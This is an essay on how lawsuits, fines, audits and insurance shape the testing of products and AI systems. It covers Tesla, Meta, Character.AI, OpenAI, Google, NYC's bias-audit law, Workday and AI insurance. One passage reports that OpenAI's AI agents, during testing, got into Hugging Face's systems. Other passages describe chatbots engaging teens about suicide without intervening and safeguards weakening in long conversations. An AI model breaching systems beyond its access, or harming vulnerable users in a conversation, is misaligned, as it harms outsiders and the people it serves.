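In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. The driver, George McGee, was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

After a fatal crash in 2016, federal accident investigators recommended that Tesla and other carmakers prevent drivers from using such systems on roads they weren't designed for, but Tesla still allowed it. Tesla argued that McGee was to blame because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic braking, and that no car of that time would have prevented the crash. Tesla also said before the trial that it didn't have some of the crash data, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from a chip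 in the car.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% to blame and set total compensatory damages at $129 million. Tesla's share of those damages was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The punitive damages are 4.7 times Tesla's share, within the Supreme Court's usual limit of nine times. Tesla had reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has said it will appeal, so the final amount could be lower.

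The main changes to Autopilot followed pressure from regulators and are hard to attribute to the verdict. Tesla added stronger warnings to two million cars in December 2023, after a federal investigation and well before the trial. In December 2025 California's motor vehicle department threatened to suspend Tesla's sales licence for 30 days because it considered the name "Autopilot" misleading. The department dropped the threat after Tesla stopped using the name in its marketing there, a change that can make drivers more careful but doesn't improve the system itself.

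### One injured user or every misled user

In March 2026, two juries penalised Meta over young people's use of its platforms, and one award was more than 60 times the other. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and Google negligent and ordered them to pay $6 million to a woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026; Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). Half of that was punitive damages, according to her lawyers (Social Media Victims Law Center, *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google*). The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies said they would appeal (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*).

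The day before that verdict, a jury in Santa Fe had ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million in civil penalties for misleading young users about safety. The state didn't have to prove that any particular child was injured. The jurors had to decide how many people under 18 had used the platforms because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the risks. According to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case*, they settled on 37,500 users and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 per user on each of two counts, misrepresentation and "unconscionable practices". The state had asked for the same amount per user for all 207,800 of its monthly teenage users.

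In October a judge in a separate New Mexico case ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy and content moderation. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that the jury had found 43,899,720 violations.

| Case against Meta | What was counted | Rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (with Google) | One plaintiff | Her damages, doubled by punitive damages | $6 million |
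| New Mexico, child safety: verdict | 37,500 users × 2 counts | $5,000 | $375 million |
| New Mexico, child safety: state's request | 207,800 users × 2 counts | $5,000 | $2.08 billion |
| New Mexico, privacy: maximum | 43.9 million violations | $5,000 | $219 billion |
| New Mexico, privacy: judgment | 43.9 million violations | about $570 | $25 billion |

The Los Angeles plaintiff received 600 times as much as New Mexico collected for each misled user. But the state could claim for everyone at once, and matching its $375 million would take 63 awards like hers. The number of violations matters even more in the privacy case, where the jury found roughly 21 for each of New Mexico's approximately 2.1 million residents. A company can estimate how many users a misleading statement might reach, but it can hardly predict whether a jury will count 37,500 violations or 43.9 million.

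The judge in the privacy case cut the total by almost 90%. The reduced total still equals about five months of Meta's profit, and according to Hendricks it grows by 15% a year, or $3.75 billion in the first year. That gives Meta a good reason not to delay, whereas Irish data protection fines accrue no interest during appeals.

### What Meta knew and what it had to change

Much of the evidence against Meta in the child safety case came from its own research. In a 2019 test, Meta found that 26% of the accounts it recommended to suspected groomers belonged to teenagers. An employee wrote in 2020 that a feature suggesting people to connect with was responsible for 80% of the improper contacts between adults and minors. Judge Bryan Biedscheid cited both records in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), and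 they helped the state win. A company that reads the judgment could decide to fix such problems or to stop measuring them.

In August 2026 Biedscheid ruled that Instagram and Facebook were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community at large. He ordered Meta to put $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people's mental health problems. The jury's penalty brought the total Meta owed to $942 million. Investors hardly reacted. Meta had made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), so it could earn back the total in about six days.

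Biedscheid also ordered changes to the products for New Mexico users under 18. Meta must limit them to 90 hours a month, hide "like" counts by default and stop most notifications at night and during school hours. He refused to order changes to the recommendation algorithms because the state's proposals were too vague to measure and probably conflicted with free speech law. He did not restrict infinite scrolling, because Meta's competitors also use it and banning it only for Meta might damage the company's business. Meta has no deadline for the changes and plans to appeal, according to PBS. The five-year period for complying pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, according to PPC Land.

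Part of the judgment concerns Meta's chatbots. Meta had expressed surprise that teenagers didn't use them as intended. Biedscheid answered that companies should expect users to misuse chatbots, maliciously or mischievously, in ways that cause harm. He ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexualised conversations between its chatbots and users under 18. If other judges agree that companies should expect misuse, a deployer that tests a chatbot only with polite, sensible questions will struggle to argue that it took reasonable care.

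Later that month Meta settled with 52 attorneys general, four of whom had just begun a trial against it in California. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, put the guaranteed payments at $12 billion and the maximum at $17.1 billion. Texas made its own deal for more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Meta will pay the $12 billion over ten years (OPB, *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'*, 2026), an average of $1.2 billion a year, or about 2% of its 2025 profit. If the yearly payments are equal, they are worth about $9.3 billion today at a 5% discount rate. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate of up to $1.4 trillion in possible penalties, so Meta settled for about 1% of that maximum. White Castle also settled for a tiny part of its theoretical liability.

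The settlement comes closer to requiring tests than the New Mexico judgment does. Within a year, Meta must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a specified accuracy. An independent auditor will get access to its raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must plan a correction, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents won't see the results.

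The settlement also addresses the risk that a safer product will lose users to its rivals, the problem that stopped Biedscheid from banning infinite scrolling. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar duties and payments, Meta will tighten its time limits and pay about $5 billion more. Meta has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to join, and it has a commercial reason to want them to.

It is hard to say how much of this Meta would have done anyway. It introduced Teen Accounts, with stricter settings for users under 18, in September 2024, nine months after New Mexico sued and 18 months before any jury reached a verdict. Meta (2026) presents them as part of a long effort to support teenagers and parents. Biedscheid noted that Meta had made significant improvements during the lawsuit. By then many other states had also sued, and several countries were considering age limits for social media.

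### Character.AI, from lawsuit to bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, most of which users create. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. She argued that the company had released a dangerous product to children without adequate safeguards. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design.

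Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and several others. They didn't disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement. Without a trial, the public learned much less about what Character.AI knew than about what Meta knew. Other chatbot companies can't tell how much the failure cost, so the settlement gives them little idea of how much to spend on preventing a similar one.

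Character.AI added safeguards quickly. When Garcia sued, it announced a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line. That December, days after two families sued in Texas, it introduced a more cautious model for teenagers. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, and the ban took full effect on 25 November. The company attributed the ban to news reports and questions from regulators. California had passed a law on companion chatbots two weeks before the announcement, and US senators had proposed a law against AI companions for minors the day before it. The lawsuits probably contributed to these changes, since the first safeguards followed them so closely that coincidence is unlikely. But the ban, the strongest measure, came when Character.AI was already at risk of losing its young users by law.

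On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, the form of American bankruptcy that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. Lawsuits were one of several causes the company gave. It said in court that high costs and possible liabilities from litigation had left it without enough cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The Character.AI Team's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) blames "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warns that the platform will close if no buyer wants to continue it.

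Character.AI has filed for bankruptcy owing more than $50 million, and Disney has made an opening bid of $20 million for its assets, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. If the $20 million were all the money available and every creditor ranked equally, each would get at most 40 cents on the dollar. Injured people with unpaid claims will probably get less, because lenders with collateral and bankruptcy lawyers are paid first, and new damages awards would add to the debt. A family that has already received its settlement should be in a much better position than one still waiting.

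The filing also automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. State attorneys general can usually continue theirs, but they can't collect money from the company outside the bankruptcy. A buyer can normally acquire the platform free of old claims. Claimants may still recover from the company's insurers, or from Google if they can show it shares responsibility.

This is the judgment-proof problem in practice, although the company had been rich. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that the company was once worth more than a billion dollars and that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that brought its founders back to Google. Much of that money reportedly went to buying out investors. Garcia sued weeks after the founders left. Investors who can sell before claims arrive have less reason to pay for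 testing, even if the company is rich while it is designing the product. Requiring start-ups to keep enough assets or insurance to cover claims for a few years after such a deal would help, though insurers may not want to cover chatbots for teenagers at an affordable price.

### OpenAI and Google

The suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, are more directly about testing before release. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued the company in San Francisco. They said OpenAI's own software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened. They also alleged the company had squeezed months of safety testing for its GPT-4o model into about a week to launch before a competitor. Employees had made a similar complaint to the Washington Post in 2024. OpenAI replied then that it hadn't cut corners, though it acknowledged the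 launch had been stressful for staff.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its court response, the company said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had violated the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. But on the day his parents sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Tests that use only single questions and answers would not detect this weakness.

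OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, about a month after the Raine suit. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages to apply stricter settings to teenagers. The company had been working on some of these measures before the suit, and the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. Still, the quick launch suggests the lawsuit and the publicity at least affected the schedule.

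The new protections have not ended the lawsuits. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced both measures. His family says that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations about ancient philosophy, and that it didn't end the conversation or alert anyone when he mentioned suicide. If their account is right, the protections didn't reach him or didn't work, and counting new safety features would overstate how much safer the product had become.

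The Habib case is one of 33 against OpenAI that Judge Ethan Schulman is coordinating in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The main legal dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues. The families say the product's emotional style is a design defect, which would allow strict liability. If OpenAI wins the dispute, the families will have to prove negligence, and how well OpenAI tested ChatGPT before release will become central to the case.

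State governments have sued OpenAI in the same way they sued Meta. Eight attorneys general sued it on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main accusation as being that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also accuse the company of releasing one model after another without enough safety testing. Nine verdicts the size of New Mexico's $375 million would come to about $3.4 billion, though each state has its own maximum and its own way of counting violations.

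Some of the states' evidence comes from OpenAI's disclosures about an incident in which its AI agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa has added a separate claim over how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents. Testing can harm outsiders if the company doesn't contain the system properly, so there is a good argument for liability. But liability may also make OpenAI and its competitors less willing to publish what goes wrong in their tests. A court could reduce that risk by penalising poor containment and not the disclosure.

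Google faces a similar suit over Gemini, its AI model. Parents in North Carolina say their 13-year-old daughter discussed suicide with Google's AI tools for months on a school laptop before the school told them. Google turned its AI tools off by default for school accounts in the same week that *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) reported the case. Parents and schools had already been criticising the company, so the suit may have had little to do with the decision. Google also switched off its ordinary search engine for these accounts, and a school that turns it back on has to accept the AI features too.

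## What AI deployers have done under penalty

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest thing to a direct test of whether fines make deployers check an AI system before they use it. It requires employers to have an independent bias audit that is less than a year old and to publish a summary of it. The remaining evidence comes from individual cases, surveys and the insurance market.

### What the bias audit measures

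The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, and for combinations such as Black women. The ratio is the group's selection rate, meaning the share of its members that the tool selects, divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose the retail chain's hiring tool advances 1,000 of 5,000 men and 720 of 4,000 women. The selection rates are 20% and 18%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.18/0.20, or 0.9. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

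American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the chain could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking it, although the figure might help rejected applicants sue under another law.

Missing data can make the ratio almost meaningless. Suppose another 1,000 applicants didn't state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected every one, it selected only 720 of 5,000 women, and the true ratio is 0.72. If it advanced all of those women, the true ratio is 1.72. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues did this calculation in *Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 conference paper, for published audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. They found that the true ratio could have been below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. The share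 fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of sexes and races as everyone else.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audits from 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job-seeker might. The search produced 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool, and only 11 employers had published both.

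Some of the 95% of employers may not have broken the law, because only those that use a covered tool need an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. The retail chain could avoid the law by telling its recruiters to give the score slightly less weight than the interview.

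Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law, lawfully decided that it didn't apply, or doesn't use such a tool at all. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One used automated tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. European firms had similarly responded to the GDPR by storing less data.

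The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not reflect how shops and warehouses recruit.

Some employers seem to have tested their tools and hidden the results. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Auditors also thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, yet only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. One employer had taken down a report with two poor results before the study began. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a duty to disclose results discourages testing, but an employer in New York could also test its tool and ignore the duty, because it was unlikely to get caught.

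Gerchick and colleagues collected more audits over a longer period. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier figure than it seems to, because a single audit contains many ratios.

The audits were often poor. Some auditors generated random scores for invented applicants, which can't show how a tool treats real ones. The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

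### Two complaints in two years

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied mainly on complaints to find violations. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and reported that it had received only two complaints. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One operator told a caller to complain to the employer instead, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Even with a perfect hotline, the department would probably have received few complaints, because applicants seldom know that a tool scored them, let alone whether it needed an audit.

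DCWP also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department took the 32 names from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so its review left out every employer that had published nothing, including any that had ignored the law completely.

The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, such as better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violators without relying on complaints, or to investigate all of the potential violations the auditors had found. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI sells bias audits, still advise employers to prepare for stricter enforcement.

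Enforcement could become stricter under Sam Levine, who took over the department in early 2026 after leading consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has more money and staff and has made algorithmic decision-making one of his priorities. The department can also reach many firms quickly. DCWP (2026) announced in February that it had sent compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies in a week, as part of a campaign against predatory agencies. Local Law 144 also covers employment agencies, and Wright and colleagues found no audits from such agencies.

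But in August 2026, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* still described enforcement of Local Law 144 as quiet. No fine under the law appears to have become public by early December.

### What an audit costs and what skipping one costs

Audit prices vary widely. Bias Audit USA charges $1,950 for one tool and says larger firms often charge tens of thousands of dollars for complex work (Langley, 2026, *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?*). A hiring software vendor told SHRM, an association of human resources managers, that an audit by the vendor's own auditor could cost $20,000 to $75,000.

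With fines of $500 to $1,500 a day, a year without an audit would cost roughly $182,500 to $547,500. The table shows how likely a full year's fine must be for the audit to save the employer money.

| Price of the audit | Chance needed at $500 a day ($182,500 a year) | Chance needed at $1,500 a day ($547,500 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,950 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| $20,000 | 11% | 3.7% |
| $75,000 | 41% | 14% |

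The fines would justify a cheap audit even if the city caught only one offender in a hundred. If it caught one in a thousand, the expected fine would be about $550 a year at the higher rate, less than any of these audit prices. Raising the chance of detection to 4% would make a $20,000 audit worth buying at the current fines. Similarly, inspections mattered more than higher fines in American mines.

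For a company to publish an audit, the expected fine for not publishing has to exceed the auditor's bill plus any added liability from a bad result. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. Suppose that publishing a low impact ratio would raise the retail chain's chance of losing a $1 million discrimination suit by five percentage points. That would add $50,000 to the expected cost of complying, so even with the $1,950 audit, the chain would comply only if it saw at least a 9.5% chance of the maximum fine.

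The federal employment regulator closed its investigations into this kind of statistical discrimination in September 2025, which makes it somewhat safer to publish a poor ratio but also weakens the incentive to correct it. Applicants can still sue. Connecticut's law on hiring tools takes effect in October 2027. According to Cunningham and Witt, it requires notices but no audit, and lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. An employer that never tests pays no fine, but it won't have that evidence if it is sued.

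### Rite Aid, a student lender and Workday

In 2023, the FTC brought a case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, over its use of face recognition. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used the technology in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of earlier thefts. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested or asked about the system's accuracy before using it, although one vendor had disclaimed any warranty of accuracy in its contract. The system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed innocent customers, searched them or called the police, and in one case stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

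Many of these errors would have been easy to notice. In one five-day period, Rite Aid's system sent more than 900 alerts for a single person, from over 130 shops between New York and Seattle. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. It also had to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and test any other biometric surveillance system before using it.

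Rite Aid paid no fine, and a large one would have added little because the company was already bankrupt when it settled. Rite Aid had switched off the cameras in 2020, when Reuters investigated them, so the ban didn't stop the practice. The company closed its last shops in 2025, so nobody will learn how well the testing requirement would have worked. Other retailers could still learn from the case that the FTC may treat a failure to test as an unfair practice even without an AI-specific law.

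In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle the state attorney general's allegations that it had not tested its automated lending models for discrimination. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the attorney general said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement also required Earnest to set up regular testing and keep records of its models. If a $75,000 test would have prevented the case, it would have been worth buying once the chance of such a settlement exceeded 3%.

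Some penalties are small. In February 2026 the Justice Department settled with Elegant Enterprise-Wide Solutions, a technology company whose AI-written job advertisements illegally invited only applicants with certain temporary visas. The penalty was $9,460, according to Shadow AI Watch (2026). Someone who knew the rules could have found the mistake by reading the advertisements before they went out, so even a penalty this small might justify checking them.

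The lawsuit against Workday could be much more expensive. Workday sells hiring software to thousands of employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and got none. He sued Workday rather than the employers, arguing that its screening tools discriminate. In 2024 a federal judge allowed him to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim go forward as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over must sign up to join. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says employers make the hiring decisions.

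Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. If only 10,000 people joined the case and each won $5,000, Workday would owe $50 million, more than 600 times the price of a $75,000 audit. The applicants haven't proved discrimination, and *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still listed the case among those testing the law in October 2026. If vendors become liable, they will have the incentive to test, and they have data from many employers and can spread the cost among them. Employers may then test less themselves, as operators did in De Chiara and colleagues' study when the developer had to pay.

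### Why companies say they test

Companies usually give several reasons for testing, which makes the effect of penalties hard to isolate. SeekOut, another vendor of hiring software, told SHRM that it had commissioned an audit both because of existing and future laws and as part of its broader responsible AI programme. Pandologic, the vendor that gave the price range for audits, had its tools audited before the New York law required anything of its customers. Neither company had paid a fine, and both could show buyers a good result. An employer that only uses such a tool has less to gain from advertising its audit.

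McKinsey's 2025 global survey suggests that companies also react to their own mistakes. About half of the respondents at organisations using AI had seen it cause a negative result, and nearly a third reported problems from inaccurate answers. Inaccuracy was also one of the risks companies most often tried to reduce. A company will fix errors that annoy its staff or customers even if it expects no fine, but it may never notice that its hiring tool turned away good applicants.

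*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little or no supervision. About 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors and malfunctions, while only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Many firms therefore seem to be delaying launches in response to risk without yet having a good way to test. The figures don't show how much companies spend on testing, or how much of the delay comes from fear of legal penalties rather than fear of losing data or customers.

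### How insurance changes the incentive

An insured deployer may pay for harm mainly through its premium, so the penalty's effect depends on whether testing lowers that premium. In the earlier refund chatbot example, a defect would do $2 million of harm, and the retail chain would spend $139,000 on testing if it had to pay for all the harm. If a policy covers the whole $2 million for a fixed premium, testing saves the chain nothing, so it doesn't test. The expected claims are then $400,000, which the insurer's honest customers help pay.

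If the insurer could observe the testing and set the premium equal to expected claims, the premium would fall from $400,000 to $100,000 once the chain did the $139,000 of tests, so the chain would again choose the best amount of testing. A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, restores some of the incentive to test even if the insurer observes nothing. With a $1 million deductible and a fixed premium, the chain would spend $100,000 × ln(1,000/500), or about $69,000, on tests, which would cut the chance of a defect from 20% to 10%.

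Much of the insurance for AI agents seems closer to the fixed premium. Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk falls under "silent coverage", general policies that neither mention AI nor charge extra for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, which is hard to reconcile with how few businesses claim to have mature controls. Many of Trout's colleagues on the report work in insurance, and Trout's company was founded to insure AI, so they have an interest in persuading businesses and insurers that current policies are inadequate.

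Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An exclusion puts the whole penalty back on the deployer. This should encourage testing by the retail chain, which can afford to pay $2 million, but not by the start-up, which has $500,000 in assets. The start-up's victims also lose the insurer as a source of compensation.

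An insurer could get the start-up to run the $139,000 test by making it a condition of cover. This works only if the start-up needs insurance, for instance because its customers or the law require it. Trout and colleagues want insurers to require performance tests and red-teaming and to use the scores when setting premiums. They think past claims will be a poor guide because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. They cite a precedent from 1894, when insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new dangers of electricity.

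Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so a single defect, unlike faulty wiring in one building, could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude losses from failures at these suppliers for now. That would protect insurers but leave deployers with a risk they can do little to test for, because they can't inspect the supplier's model or control when it changes.

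Experience with cyber insurance also gives reason to doubt that insurers will pay for better engineering. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on interviews with people who respond to cyberattacks. After an attack, insurers often have the policyholder call a lawyer first, and the lawyer then hires the technical investigators, partly so that their findings stay confidential in court. To protect that confidentiality, lawyers often tell the investigators not to write a full report or recommend improvements. The company then learns less about preventing the next attack, and its insurer learns less about which precautions work.

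This can make financial sense for an insurer. A lawyer can reduce the cost of a claim that has already arrived, while an engineer's work may prevent a claim years later, when the customer has moved to another insurer. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured technical report before settling a major AI claim. The report could show insurers which tests would have caught the defect. But a deployer facing other lawsuits would have good reason to resist, because victims' lawyers could demand the same report.
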